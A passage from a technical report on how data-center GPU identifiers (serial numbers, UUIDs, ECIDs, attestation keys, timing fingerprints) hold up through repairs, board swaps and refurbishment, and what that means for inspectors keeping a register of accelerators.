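| B200 | Module, 1 GPU | Baseboard, either without GPUs or with 8 | Lenovo |
| B300 | Module, 1 GPU | Baseboard without GPUs | Lenovo |
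| GB200 NVL4 | Board, apparently 2 GPUs | None listed | Lenovo |
| GB300 NVL72 | Compute tray, 4 GPUs | None listed | Lenovo |

### The system board

In an eight-GPU server, the GPUs aren't on the system board, so replacing that board changes none of their identifiers. The swap does change the serial number the server reports, but usually only until the technician programs the old number into the new board.

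HPE's *Replace the system board on a server that has a server profile* covers servers managed with HPE's OneView software. After fitting the new board, the technician enters the old board's serial number and product ID in the server's settings. Both are also on a tag attached to the server. At the end of the procedure, OneView recognizes the machine as the same server.

Lenovo's *Update the machine type and serial number* requires technicians to update the server's serial number after replacing the system board. They can type it into a setup menu or send it with a command, even from another computer on the network. According to Dell's support article *PowerEdge*, the server keeps a backup of its service tag, Dell's name for the serial number, on a separate flash device. When the server detects a new system board, it offers to restore the tag.

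A server's serial number therefore lasts as long as a person or program keeps copying it. This is sensible for warranties and software licenses, since the customer still has, for most purposes, the same server. But a matching number isn't evidence that any particular part is original. Nor is a different number evidence that the GPUs have changed, because a technician may have forgotten to copy the old number or mistyped a digit. An inspector would then find an unlisted server with eight listed GPUs inside.

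Some trays hold two servers, and their serial numbers are even more clearly a matter of convention. Lenovo's *Update the Vital Product Data (VPD)*, in the version for such a tray, has the technician form a new processor board's serial number by adding an A or a B to the one on the tray's label, depending on which side of the tray the board is on.

The server also has its own UUID, unrelated to those of its GPUs. Lenovo's *Update the Vital Product Data (VPD)* for another server lists the serial number as required after a board swap but the UUID as optional. An inspector may therefore find the old serial number with a new server UUID, which would be a good sign that someone has replaced the system board. This mismatch won't appear if the technician copies both, and Lenovo recommends copying the UUID where possible because the server's licenses are tied to it.

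On some Lenovo servers, a technician can enter a serial number in the setup menu only if the field is empty, and on a new, unused board the menu allows only one update. However, Lenovo offers its command-line tool for cases in which the menu blocks a change, so the restriction helps prevent mistakes but does not stop an owner who wants to change the number.

Suppose an owner electronically copies the serial number of a server with eight H100s to an older server, moves the label across, and then sells the H100 server. The older server's printed and electronic numbers would match, so comparing them is a much weaker check for a server than for a GPU. The inspector would have to read the GPUs' own identifiers to discover that the H100s were gone.

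An honest repair can produce duplicate serial numbers as well. Neither HPE's nor Lenovo's replacement steps include erasing the serial number from the old system board. If a refurbisher later repairs that board and installs it in another server without entering a new number, two working servers could report the same serial number.

In a GB200 or GB300 system, the CPUs and GPUs share a board, so replacing the main board also replaces GPUs. If the technician then copies the old serial number to the new board, as instructed, the server's identity stays the same even though its accelerators have changed.

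### Moves during fault-finding

Technicians also move working GPUs to find out what is broken. Nvidia's *RMA Process* (2023), an older guide to warranty returns for data-center cards, recommends replacing the suspect GPU with one known to work to see whether the problem goes away. It also recommends putting the suspect GPU into a different server to see whether the problem recurs there.

These moves are a normal part of a warranty claim. If a GPU passes Nvidia's diagnostic program but the customer still sees failures, Nvidia asks for data showing that the failure follows that GPU. The most direct way to get that data is to move the GPU.

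Suppose server A has errors, and a technician swaps its suspect GPU with a good one from server B. Each GPU keeps its UUID, per-device identifier, serial number and operating history. Only its slot, PCI bus ID and host server change. If nobody moves the GPUs back, an inspector who checks server A will find one accelerator missing and one that isn't on that server's list. Checking server B as well resolves both discrepancies, since the two servers together still hold the same accelerators.

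A test that replaces the suspect GPU with a spare from the shelf is harder to follow. The spare shows up in software as a new GPU, but software can't see the suspect GPU once it's on the shelf. The inspector has to find it there and check it by hand.

Nvidia's guide asks customers to run a program called nvidia-bug-report as soon as a problem appears. The resulting file includes information from nvidia-smi, which would normally show which GPUs were in the server at that moment. If the owner keeps the files from before and after the test, an inspector could compare them to see where the GPU went.

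The guide was written for plug-in cards, which are fairly easy to move. In an eight-GPU server, a Dell technician has to remove the whole GPU tray, which takes two people to carry, before reaching a module, so such exchanges are probably less common there. In a GB300 rack, a technician could run the same test only by exchanging whole trays, which would move four GPUs at once.

### The swaps compared

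In the table below, a GPU's own identifiers are its ECIDs, per-device identifier, UUID, serial number and infoROM history.

| Swap | GPUs replaced | The GPUs' own identifiers | Baseboard or tray serial number | Position numbers | Server serial number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One module | 1 | One set leaves, one arrives | Stays | Stay | Stays |
| Baseboard, old GPUs moved across | 0 | All eight sets stay in the server | Baseboard's changes | Change for any GPU that goes into a different socket | Stays |
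| Baseboard with GPUs attached | 8 | Eight sets leave, eight arrive | Baseboard's changes | Stay | Stays |
| GB200 NVL4 board | Apparently 2 | Two sets leave, two arrive | Tray's stays | Stay | Changes unless someone copies the old one |
| GB300 compute tray | 4 | Four sets leave, four arrive | Tray's changes | Stay | Changes unless someone copies the old one |
| System board of an eight-GPU server | 0 | All eight sets stay in the server | Stays | Normally stay | Changes until the technician writes the old one onto the new board |
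| Two GPUs exchanged within a server | 0 | Both sets stay in the server | Stays | Change for both GPUs | Stays |
| Two GPUs exchanged between servers | 0 across the site | Each set moves with its GPU | Both stay | Change for both GPUs | Both stay, but each GPU is now in the other server |

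## Do on-chip identifiers survive rework and refurbishment?

Data center technicians swap whole modules and trays, but repair depots also work on the modules themselves, a practice known as rework. A depot can replace a small part on a module's board, turn off a faulty section of memory or, at the extreme, unsolder the package and put it on another board. Rework matters to a register because it can separate a GPU's silicon from its serial number, which a module swap never does.

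Independent shops already do some of this work on AI chips. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025) reported that about a dozen companies in China were repairing GPUs that the United States bars from export to China, mostly H100s. One shop handled up to 500 chips a month and another up to 200, so together they could repair up to 8,400 a year. The shops generally diagnose and repair faults in circuit boards and GPU memory, and replace broken parts. Nvidia can't legally repair or replace these chips in China, so it would normally have no record of the work.

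### Can a technician replace the memory?

On a consumer graphics card, the memory chips are separate components on the circuit board around the GPU. The GeForce RTX 4090, for example, has twelve 2-gigabyte chips. A technician can melt the solder under one chip, lift it off and solder on another. Tom's Hardware's *$142 upgrade kit and spare modules turn Nvidia RTX 4090 24GB* gives a price of $24 for a new memory chip and describes a technician who got his for free from defective cards. The GPU, board and label all stay in place, so the card's identifiers should not change.

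Data-center GPUs such as the H100 and B300 instead use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), in stacks inside the package. The stacks and the compute dies sit on a silicon interposer, a thin piece of silicon whose wiring connects them. Microbumps, solder joints a few hundredths of a millimeter apart, join the parts. Solder can be melted again, which raises the question of whether a depot could replace a bad stack.

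There is no documented case of anyone replacing a die or memory stack inside an accelerator's package after its sale. No packaging expert has flatly ruled it out either, so the case against it rests on how hard manufacturers try to keep defective parts out of these packages. ServeTheHome, covering a 2026 presentation by the memory maker SK hynix, describes a test of every finished stack before packaging, so that a defective one doesn't use up expensive interposer space. *CATCH* (2025), a cost model for packages with several dies, counts an assembly with an undetected bad die as scrap, along with all its good dies. Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding* reports that one unrecoverable defect in one memory die ruins the whole stack. If factories throw these assemblies away, a repair depot with less suitable equipment is unlikely to be taking them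 apart.

Future packages may make it impossible to replace a die after the package leaves the factory. Some manufacturers are moving to hybrid bonding, which joins copper directly to copper without solder. Adeia's *Reworkable Die-to-Wafer Hybrid Bonding Processes Enable Higher-Yield Semiconductor Integration* explains that nobody can separate the parts without damage once the maker has heated the joint to strengthen it. Adeia has developed a way to remove a die before that step, but it works for only about a week at room temperature, or a month or more in cold storage, so it couldn't be used for a replacement years later. HBM4 still uses microbumps, so this doesn't yet apply to the memory in AI accelerators.

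Two field studies of memory errors support the view that operators don't replace HBM stacks. *Removing Obstacles before Breaking Through the Memory Wall* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) followed more than 60,000 stacks in about 15,000 accelerators for over two years. Just under 0.4% of the stacks (229) had errors that called for immediate action. Its examples of such action are using spare rows of memory, taking damaged areas out of use and replacing a DIMM, the plug-in memory stick of an ordinary server. The paper doesn't mention replacing an HBM stack.

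*Cordial*, the second study, by Gu, Gu and colleagues, covers more than 80,000 HBM stacks. It describes each processor as having "sockets" for HBM, but the word probably doesn't mean that the memory can be unplugged. When errors are scattered too widely for spare rows to help, the paper's remedy is to switch from the affected bank (one block of memory cells) to a spare one already in the stack, or to replace the whole processor.

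The "memory repair" that the Chinese shops offer for H100s is therefore unlikely to involve installing a new stack. It could mean disabling the faulty part, which would preserve the accelerator's identity because all the silicon stays, or replacing the whole package, which would change its identity. BNN Bloomberg's report doesn't specify.

### Repairs that work around a fault

Manufacturers build spare capacity into the memory because it is hard to reach after assembly. Semiconductor Engineering's *Are You Ready For HBM4?* notes that engineers can't probe the connections inside an assembled package, which makes faults hard to diagnose. The HBM standard therefore includes a way to test the connections and repair a failed one without a probe, as Synopsys explains in an account of a chip it worked on with Socionext.

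Nvidia's GPUs can also replace a failing row of memory cells with a spare row. Nvidia's *GPU Memory Error Management* gives a limit of 512 such replacements on an A100 or H100, each taking effect after a GPU reset. The GPU's identifiers stay the same, but Nvidia's *User Visible Statistics* shows that the GPU records each replacement in the infoROM on its board.

The record of replaced memory rows could help an inspector because it is stored on the board, so it would presumably stay with the old board if a depot moved the package to a new one. Suppose an inspector reads 14 replaced rows from a GPU in March and none from a GPU with the same UUID in September. The silicon is probably the same, but someone may have changed the board or rewritten the board's memory. This is an inference from where the record is stored, and nobody appears to have tested it.

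Some GPUs of the newer Blackwell generation can also replace a whole memory channel, one of the separate paths to the memory, with a spare, according to Nvidia's *RAS Repair*. After two row replacements in the same bank, the next uncorrectable error there triggers the repair if a spare channel is available, and the change takes effect after a reboot. The GPU can replace a slice of its L2 cache in the same way. This cache is working memory on the compute die, so the repair changes which parts of that die are in use.

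The same may become possible for the processing cores. A user's nvidia-smi printout from May 2026, in the thread *Volatile Uncorr. ECC* on Nvidia's developer forum, has one line for a pending channel repair and another for a pending repair of a TPC, a small block of cores. Both lines read "No" for that GPU. An inspector could use them to find a GPU with a pending repair, but they wouldn't necessarily reveal a completed one.

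These repairs don't add or remove any parts of the accelerator. Judged by its physical silicon, a GPU that has used all its spares is still the same chip, and its fixed identifiers should not change.

A memory bank's spare rows eventually run out. Nvidia's *RMA Policy* lists, as one reason for a return, an uncorrectable error in a bank where eight rows have already been replaced because of such errors. The GPU sets a failure flag, and the customer can return the GPU if Nvidia's diagnostic program confirms the failure. Operators may act on a similar signal themselves. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) reports that the staff of Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, monitor failed row replacements and replace GPUs that repeatedly report them. They replace the whole GPU, so a fault in one memory stack changes all of the accelerator's identifiers.

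### The HBM3 repair that made attestation fail

One of Nvidia's memory repairs for certain Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100, had a side effect directly relevant to identity. Nvidia's *SecureAI Attestation Advisory* explains it.

A customer who suspects that a GPU is faulty runs Nvidia's diagnostics before returning it. If the diagnostics find a faulty channel in the GPU's HBM3 memory, they can turn the channel off permanently by blowing fuses in the chip. The GPU then continues to operate normally, so the customer keeps it. Nvidia introduced this repair to improve reliability and avoid unnecessary returns.

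A GPU that Nvidia's diagnostics had repaired by turning off a memory channel could fail attestation, in which a chip signs a report on its identity and condition for someone else to check. Part of that check compares measurements of the hardware with the values Nvidia expects. Turning off a memory channel changes the measurements, and drivers older than version r550.127.05 didn't accept the new values, so attestation could fail with an error message about mismatched measurements.

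The advisory lists five affected driver versions: 550.54.14, 550.54.15, 550.90.07, 550.90.12 and 550.113. Its title gives a range that ends at 550.90.12, so a customer who reads only the title might wrongly think 550.113 is safe. Nvidia recommends upgrading to r550.127.05 or later. It also suggests that customers who see the failure start by showing the advisory to their security teams, to confirm that the cause is a known hardware change and not a break-in.

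The chip in this case is physically the same. Nobody opened the package, and the dies, board and label are unchanged. But its recorded condition is different, and the older drivers treated that difference as a failure. A register that identified each accelerator by its exact hardware measurements would have made the same mistake on a larger scale, closing the GPU's entry and opening a new one even though the GPU had never left its socket.

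A dishonest owner whose GPU fails attestation because of tampering could also blame a memory repair and cite Nvidia's advisory as evidence. An inspector can test this claim by asking for the newer driver and running attestation again. If the mismatch remains, a repaired channel does not explain it.

Because nobody can restore a blown fuse, the repair also leaves a permanent mark. Suppose an inspector has reliable evidence that a GPU had a channel turned off this way in March. If a GPU with the same serial number has all its channels working in September, it must have different silicon. If all the channels worked in March and one is off in September, the silicon could still be the same, since a channel could have failed between the two visits. Blackwell's channel repair may not leave as permanent a mark. Nvidia's description of it doesn't mention fuses, and it is unclear whether the repair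 changes the GPU's attested measurements.

### A package moved to another board

The strongest test of an on-chip identifier is a repair that takes the chip off its board. Technicians do this regularly with consumer cards. According to I-Connect007, the technician generally removes any heat spreader, glue and other material around the package, detaches the package from the board, cleans off the old solder and attaches new solder balls to the underside. The package is then ready for another board.

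Factories in China move the GPU and memory chips from gaming cards onto new boards for AI work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090*. They usually do this to add memory. An ordinary RTX 4090 board has memory chips on one side only, and the replacement board has room for them on both, which doubles the total from 24 to 48 gigabytes. A bare board with a cooler costs about $142, and twelve extra memory chips at $24 each bring the upgrade to $430. The modified cards are on general sale, and Tom's Hardware's *Blower-style RTX 4090 48GB teardown reveals dual-sided memory configuration* covers one that retailed in Russia for the equivalent of $4,400.

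A repair shop may do the same thing just to save a working GPU. Tom's Hardware's *Repair wizard converts an RTX 4080 into 4080 Super using BGA magic* describes a technician at Northwest Repair who had an RTX 4080 Super with a board beyond repair. He moved its GPU and memory to an ordinary RTX 4080 board that had arrived from China with its GPU already removed. The board was warped, and he had to remove the GPU again more than once before the card started. He had twelve more cards waiting for donor boards.

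The finished card was a 4080 Super on a board made for a 4080, so anyone who went by the board would get the model wrong. The technician also moved the chip that holds the card's start-up software, because the GPU needs the version for its own model. An identifier stored on a board normally stays there, but it can follow the GPU if a technician moves the memory chip that contains it.

When the package is moved to a new board, the ECIDs and the device key move with it, and the per-device identifier and the UUID probably do too. The printed label, board part number and operating history are those of the new board, and the electronic serial number probably is too. Neither account of these repairs includes identifiers read before and after the move, so this division is inferred from where each item is stored.

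Nvidia's consumer cards don't seem to report a serial number through software, so the UUID would be the practical way to recognize a rebuilt RTX 4090.

It is unclear whether anyone moves H100 or B300 packages between modules. There would be good reason to, since the package on a module with a broken board may still work. One of the Chinese shops charges about 10% of a GPU's original price per repair, so its customers save a lot if the silicon still works. But a data-center package is large and contains many delicate joints of its own, so a method that succeeds with gaming cards may not work as reliably.

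### Why fuses outlast labels and stored numbers

An ECID survives rework and refurbishment because the factory writes it to the die before the die is packaged or mounted on a board. Every later repair is to the assembly around the die, so a depot that replaces a board, a cooler or a label doesn't change the ECID.

Stored numbers are more vulnerable. They last only as long as the memory chip that holds them, and they can be damaged by accident. Nvidia's manual lists an nvidia-smi error code for a corrupted infoROM. A printed label is the least durable, because it can peel off, and a technician who replaces the part it is attached to will throw the label away too.

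Repackaging the die would be a more serious way to disguise a chip, but it leaves traces. According to nacicankaya, a laboratory can look for them in the bonds, materials and surface of a suspect chip. Residues of the acids used to dissolve a package should also be detectable in principle, although nacicankaya found no published work demonstrating this for tampering. Such an examination would suit a handful of suspicious chips but would not be practical for routine inspection of thousands.

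An inspector can't always read the most durable number. If a GPU is too badly damaged to respond to software, the label is the easiest of the three numbers to check, although the least durable.

### A refurbished module in another customer's server

BNN Bloomberg's sources say that Nvidia usually replaces GPUs that fail under warranty outside China, and that the warranty normally lasts three years. The failed module may still be used for a long time if a depot can repair it and return it to stock.

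It is unclear whether a refurbished module keeps its serial number. Nvidia's description of the number as immutable suggests that a repaired board should keep it, but the manual doesn't cover refurbishment. A depot that puts a customer's package on a new board could keep the new board's number or copy the old one across, as server technicians do after replacing a system board. Nvidia or the server makers may have published a rule for this elsewhere.

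The consequences depend on the depot's work. The table assumes that the depot leaves stored numbers and labels as they are.

| Depot's work | Identifiers in the silicon | Board serial number | Operating history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces a small part on the board | Stay | Stays | Stays, unless the part is the memory that holds it |
| Turns off a memory channel with fuses | Stay, but attested measurements change | Stays | Stays |
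| Moves the package to another board | Stay with the package | Becomes the other board's | Becomes the other board's |
| Puts a different package on the old board | Change | Stays | Stays with the old board |

Suppose a cloud company returns a failed H100 to a repair depot in March, and the depot sells the repaired module to a university in June. If the depot replaced only a small part, the module's serial number and UUID will both match the cloud company's old records. Anyone who compares the two inventories can see that they list the same accelerator.

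If the depot moved the package to another board, the university's inventory will list a new serial number. A register of serial numbers would show one H100 disappearing in March and a seemingly unrelated one appearing in June. Their matching UUIDs would show that they contain the same chip.

If the depot kept the board and fitted a different package, the serial number would match although all the silicon had changed. The operating history could also mislead, since the board might show 12,000 hours of use for a GPU that had never run before. An inspector who checked only the serial number and the hours would wrongly conclude that the GPU was the original. The agreement between the two adds very little evidence because both come from the board.

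## Can a repaired chip prove that it is the same chip?

A matching UUID can link a refurbished H100 to its old inventory entry, but an inspector usually reads the UUID from a computer that the owner controls. Recent Nvidia GPUs can provide stronger evidence by signing reports about themselves with their device keys. If a GPU returns from repair and signs with the same key, it almost certainly still contains the die that holds the key.

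### Proof by device key

The GPU signs with its private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce a new one.

Nvidia fuses a private key into the GPU at manufacture. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the GPU never exposes this key to software, firmware or the host system. In normal use, a driver or repair technician can therefore request a signature but can't copy the key to another GPU.

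The inspector also has to know that the public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU. Nvidia provides a certificate for this, a statement about the GPU's public key that Nvidia signs with its own key. The certificates form a chain starting from a root that Nvidia controls, and the key in each certificate is used to check the signature on the next. Nvidia publishes its certificates through a public web service (Nvidia, 2025), so an inspector doesn't have to rely on the owner's copies.

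A check then works as follows:

1. The inspector's computer generates a long random number, which serves as the challenge.
2. The driver on the server passes the number to the GPU and requests a report.
3. The GPU combines the number with measurements of its firmware and hardware settings, and signs the result with its private key.
4. The inspector's computer follows the certificates from the GPU back to Nvidia's root and asks Nvidia's service whether the company has revoked any of them.
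5. It checks the signature with the public key in the GPU's certificate and confirms that the report contains the number from step 1.
6. It compares the measurements with the reference values that Nvidia provides for that firmware and driver.

A developer's post on Nvidia's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, outlines much the same sequence. Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, which defines the fields in the result, has separate entries for the signature, random number, certificates and measurements. According to Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*, the procedure for a single GPU is the same for the Hopper and Blackwell generations.

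The random number prevents an owner from reusing an old report. Without it, an owner could save a signed report, sell the GPU and present the same report at every later inspection. In Nvidia's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example*, the number is 256 bits long, so nobody could guess it in advance. But the example program generates the number itself, on the server. An inspector should supply the number instead, because an owner who controls the program could make it reuse the number from a saved report.

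The owner's driver still carries the messages, but the inspector has much less need to trust it. A modified driver could block a report, but changing a signed report would invalidate the signature, and the inspector would detect this as long as they check the signature on a separate computer.

An inspector can check up to eight GPUs in one request to Intel's attestation service, which forwards their reports to Nvidia (Intel, 2026), so 1,000 accelerators would take at least 125 requests. Nvidia's multi-GPU example covers a server with eight H100s and the four switch chips that connect them. Each switch has its own identifier, which could help an inspector recognize a baseboard repair. If a technician had moved the old GPUs to a new baseboard, all eight GPU identities would match the previous inspection, but all four switch identifiers would be new.

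A valid report shows that a GPU with a particular key answered the challenge, but it doesn't show where that GPU is. The owner's computer could forward the challenge to a GPU in another country and return the answer. Location checks deal with this by timing the response. An inspector on site can more simply disconnect the server from outside networks, collect the signed reports, and check them later.

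*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that a GPU in confidential computing mode, the security mode that uses attestation, turns off its JTAG test port and limits the management controller to anonymous information about the card's health. An inspector would have to turn this mode off to read an ECID through the test port or compare serial numbers through the controller, so neither check can be done at the same time as attestation.

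Owners may not want to leave confidential computing mode on permanently because it can reduce throughput. When Nvidia ran one language model on a B300 server, the reduction was between 1% and 7.5%, depending on the workload. Older accelerators are a bigger problem for a register. Nvidia introduced confidential computing with the Hopper generation, so inspectors can't count on this kind of proof for A100s, which predate Hopper.

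### The same silicon in a different condition

In a signed report, the signature and certificate support the claim that the chip is the same silicon, while the measurements support the claim that it is in the condition Nvidia expects. A repair can invalidate the second claim without affecting the first, as happened when Nvidia's HBM3 memory repair made some Hopper GPUs fail attestation.

Nvidia's software also gives one overall result, true or false, for all the GPUs in a request. An inspector who read only this value might conclude that a repaired GPU was an impostor. The separate results are more useful:

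| Signature and certificate | Identity in the register | Measurements | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Same | Match | The same silicon, in a condition Nvidia expects |
| Valid | Same | Don't match | The same silicon, but a repair, a firmware change or tampering may have altered its condition |
| Valid | Different | Match | A genuine GPU, but not the listed one |
| Nvidia has revoked the certificate | Same | Either | The key is the recorded one, but Nvidia no longer vouches for it |
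| Invalid signature | Any | Any | No proof of identity |
| No report | Unknown | None | Nothing |

A mismatch in the measurements is easier to investigate if the inspector knows which measurement changed. The first version of Nvidia's result format could list the mismatched measurements with their expected and actual values. The current version defines a field for success or failure but none for those details. An inspector may therefore need a more detailed log to determine whether a memory repair explains a failure.

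A revoked certificate doesn't by itself show that anyone has replaced the chip. Nvidia's format includes a field for the reason for revocation and a special warning for certificates on hold. In ordinary certificate systems, a hold is a suspension that the issuer can lift.

The evidence for the two claims can also expire at different times. In Intel's sample result for two Blackwell GPUs, the certificates for the GPUs' own reports expire at the end of 9999, which in practice means never. The certificates for Nvidia's reference measurements expire in late 2027. A GPU returned from repair in 2030 could still prove its identity, but the inspector would need newer reference files to check its condition.

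*EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard from employees of Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia, separates the claims more clearly. Its sample result for a Blackwell GPU has separate entries for the individual device, its hardware configuration and its fuses. The device and configuration match the reference data. The fuses are "unmatched", which in the draft means that the reference data has no entry for them, but the GPU still gets a positive overall status. This is only an example in an unfinished document, but a register could use the same arrangement to record a fuse-based repair without opening a new entry for the GPU.

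The key identifies only the part that holds it, so a valid signature doesn't show whether the board is original. It also doesn't directly show that the memory stacks, or both compute dies in a B300, are original.

In other equipment, the key used to attest to a chip's firmware may be stored outside that chip. In the switch trays of its GB200 racks, Nvidia stores some keys in separate security chips on the board. If a technician replaced the neighboring switch chip and left the security chip in place, the tray could presumably still sign with the old key. A register that accepted signatures from all kinds of hardware would have to record where each maker stores the key.

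### A dead chip proves nothing

A GPU can sign a report only if it has power and its security processor works. Otherwise, the key may still be in its fuses, but the GPU can't use it, so the inspector can't cryptographically distinguish it from any other dead GPU of the same model.

Repairs begin with faulty GPUs, and a dead GPU cannot answer a challenge to prove its identity. Suppose an H100 fails in March and a technician puts it on a shelf. In April, the owner shows the inspector a dead H100 with the right label. It may be the listed GPU, or it may be a cheaper scrap module with that GPU's sticker on it, and the listed GPU may be working in another building.

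A report can be missing even when the GPU hasn't failed. For example, Intel's C-language software for collecting reports returns an error if any GPU in the server is of an unsupported type. An inspector should therefore try to collect a report from each GPU separately before treating the whole server as unverified.

Some dead GPUs can prove their identity again after repair. If a depot replaces a failed power component on the module, the GPU should sign with the same key as before. The inspector can then confirm that it is the listed GPU, if someone recorded its identity before it failed.

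If the silicon itself is beyond repair, the chip can no longer produce proof of its identity. The owner can show a label, a repair history and the remains of the module, but the inspector has to judge these as physical evidence.

### Permanent and semi-permanent identifiers

A signed report must identify the device it describes. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published a format for such identifiers in April 2025 as RFC 9711, *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*. The token is a small package of signed statements about a device. It has one type of identifier that must never change and another that may change at certain points in the device's life.

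The permanent type is the universal entity ID, or UEID. It identifies an individual manufactured object, not a model, and no two products should have the same one. A manufacturer can build it from a random number of at least 128 bits, a registered hardware address, or the number that identifies a mobile phone. A hash of several existing identifiers may take the place of the random number. Software that receives a UEID must treat it as a meaningless string, because the manufacturer may switch methods.

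The standard says a UEID "MUST NOT change for a given entity", but it doesn't define when a device with replaced parts is still the same entity. A UEID can identify a whole product or a part inside it. For a GB300 tray, a manufacturer could give one UEID to the tray and a separate one to each of its four GPUs. If a repair replaced one GPU, the tray could keep its UEID while the new GPU had a different one. UEIDs are therefore suitable for a register, but its operator still has to choose which object to track.

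The semi-permanent type, or SUEID, has the same format but may change at certain events in the device's life. The standard's examples are a change of owner, a factory reset and enrollment in a device management system. Repair isn't among them, but a more specific rulebook could add it. A device can have several SUEIDs, each labeled with its purpose.

A register could use both types of identifier. The permanent one would stay with the silicon, and a semi-permanent one labeled "board" could change when a depot moved the package to a new module. An inspector who found the old UEID with a new board identifier would know that the silicon was the same and that a repair record should exist.

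Nvidia's tokens use only the permanent type. Nvidia follows RFC 9711 and returns one overall token plus a separate one for each GPU or switch. Its list of GPU fields includes a UEID but no SUEID. Intel's sample matches the list and shows a different UEID for each of the two GPUs. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes shared designs for data-center hardware, includes both types in its token format but makes them optional, so a device could follow the format and have neither.

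The first version of Nvidia's token format included the GPU's UUID, but the second and third versions list only the UEID. If an inventory identifies GPUs by UUID, an inspector can't look up an entry directly from a token in the newer formats. The clerk should record both numbers at registration, ideally in the same session.

Intel's guide doesn't explain how Nvidia derives the UEID either. If the UEID comes from the fused key or the per-device identifier, it should survive any repair that keeps the die. A UEID derived from a certificate would be less stable. One of Nvidia's checks compares a firmware identifier in the certificate with the one in the attestation report, so some certificates may change after a firmware update, which a depot might well install. Nvidia could remove this doubt by publishing the derivation.

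The UEIDs in Intel's sample are also 48 digits long, while RFC 9711 allows at most 44 characters in this format. They may be made-up values for the documentation. If the UEIDs in real tokens are just as long, software that enforces the limit could reject them, and a database with 44-character fields could cut off the last four digits.

### Fingerprints as an alternative

Nvidia does not design its device keys to resist advanced physical attacks, which Nertney and Mandakolathur say are outside the scope of its protections. A fingerprint would not rely on a stored secret. It is a measurement of the small manufacturing differences between chips of the same model, and ideally only the original chip could reproduce it.

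The idea comes partly from research on online tracking. DrawnApart, a technique that Laor and colleagues published in 2022, used a script on a web page to measure differences in speed among a GPU's execution units. It could tell apart computers with the same hardware and software. In data collected over several months from more than 2,500 volunteers' devices, adding DrawnApart to an existing tracker increased the median time it could follow a device by up to 67%. Laor and colleagues were warning about a privacy risk, but the same ability to tell devices apart would be useful to an inspector.

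Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, apply the idea to data-center GPUs. They propose recording each GPU's fingerprints before sale and having trusted servers later prompt the GPU to reproduce them. They designed the system for location checks, but a register could use the same fingerprints to recognize a repaired GPU.

Their method races a GPU's many streaming multiprocessors (blocks of processing cores) against one another. In each round, one thread (a single sequence of instructions) on each multiprocessor waits for a short time and then adds one to a shared counter. The hardware handles these additions one at a time, so the value each thread reads shows its place in the order. Small differences between GPUs affect this order. The program repeats the race for many rounds, and the list of all the values is the fingerprint.

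Hohentanner and colleagues had already fingerprinted GPUs with a similar race in 2025. Tee and Happel added a warm-up period, more rounds and periodic synchronization across the GPU to make the differences easier to detect. They also made the race depend on a seed, a number that sets the waiting times and selects the threads. A different seed produces a different fingerprint on the same GPU, so the inspector can use a new one each time, for the same reason that a key check uses a new random number.

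Tee and Happel measure the distance between two fingerprints by adding up the sizes of the differences between corresponding values. For two very short fingerprints, (4, 9, 2) and (5, 7, 2), the distance would be 1 + 2 + 0 = 3. A small distance suggests that both came from the same GPU.

Tee and Happel tested the method on 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs rented through the cloud provider vast.ai. The H200 belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H100. They ran two seeds ten times each on every GPU, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For each GPU and seed, eight runs served as the registered record and the other two as the later check. The program compared each check with all 192 registered fingerprints for that seed and chose the GPU with the closest one. They then combined the results over the possible ways of dividing the runs.

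| Check | Correct identifications | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 98.8% | 97.3% to 99.5% |
| Better match from two runs | 100% | 98.5% to 100% |

An accuracy of 98.8% means about six mistakes in 480 attempts. These occurred because a GPU occasionally produced a fingerprint very different from its others. Running the check twice and keeping the closer match removed all the errors. In another test, with eight GPUs and 16 seeds, fingerprints from different seeds were clearly separate.

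### Why 24 GPUs are too few

This result is promising for a first test, but it is far from showing that the method would work for a national inventory. The 24 GPUs form only 276 pairs. If one pair in 10,000 had fingerprints too similar to tell apart, the experiment would have had only about a 3% chance of including such a pair. At the same rate, each GPU in an inventory of a million would be indistinguishable from about 100 others.

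If the true accuracy of the two-run check were 98.5%, the bottom of its confidence interval, a million checks would produce about 15,000 mistakes. The real uncertainty is probably larger. The confidence intervals are about what one would calculate from 480 independent runs and 240 independent pairs, but all the runs came from the same 24 GPUs. One or two unusual GPUs could have caused most of the errors, and another group of 24 might contain none or several.

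An inspector would also usually need to determine whether the module in a server is one particular listed GPU or a substitute, whereas the experiment looked for the closest match among 24 known GPUs. There is always a closest match, even for a GPU that isn't in the register, so the inspector would need a maximum distance beyond which to reject the match. A genuine GPU would fail on the occasional odd run if the limit were too strict, and a similar GPU could pass if it were too loose.

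Comparing the GPU with a single entry makes the size of the inventory less of a problem, because the inspector doesn't have to search a million records. An owner who wanted to substitute another GPU would have to find one similar enough to pass. But someone would still have to measure how often two GPUs are that similar, which would require testing far more than 24 GPUs.

The time needed for registration would be manageable. An inspector who planned to check each GPU four times a year for five years, with a new seed each time, would need to register 20 seeds. At eight runs per seed, this would take 464 seconds, or just under eight minutes, per GPU. That is a minimum, because Tee and Happel expect that a larger inventory would need more runs to stay accurate. Inspectors would have to register GPUs that are already in data centers at the first visit, because those GPUs would have no fingerprint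 from before their sale.

The method's security is also unproven. It fails if an owner can calculate the right fingerprint without having the GPU, and Tee and Happel did not test whether anyone could. They suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs and keeping some in reserve, so that an owner who defeated the known ones could still face a new one.

### What repair and age might do to a fingerprint

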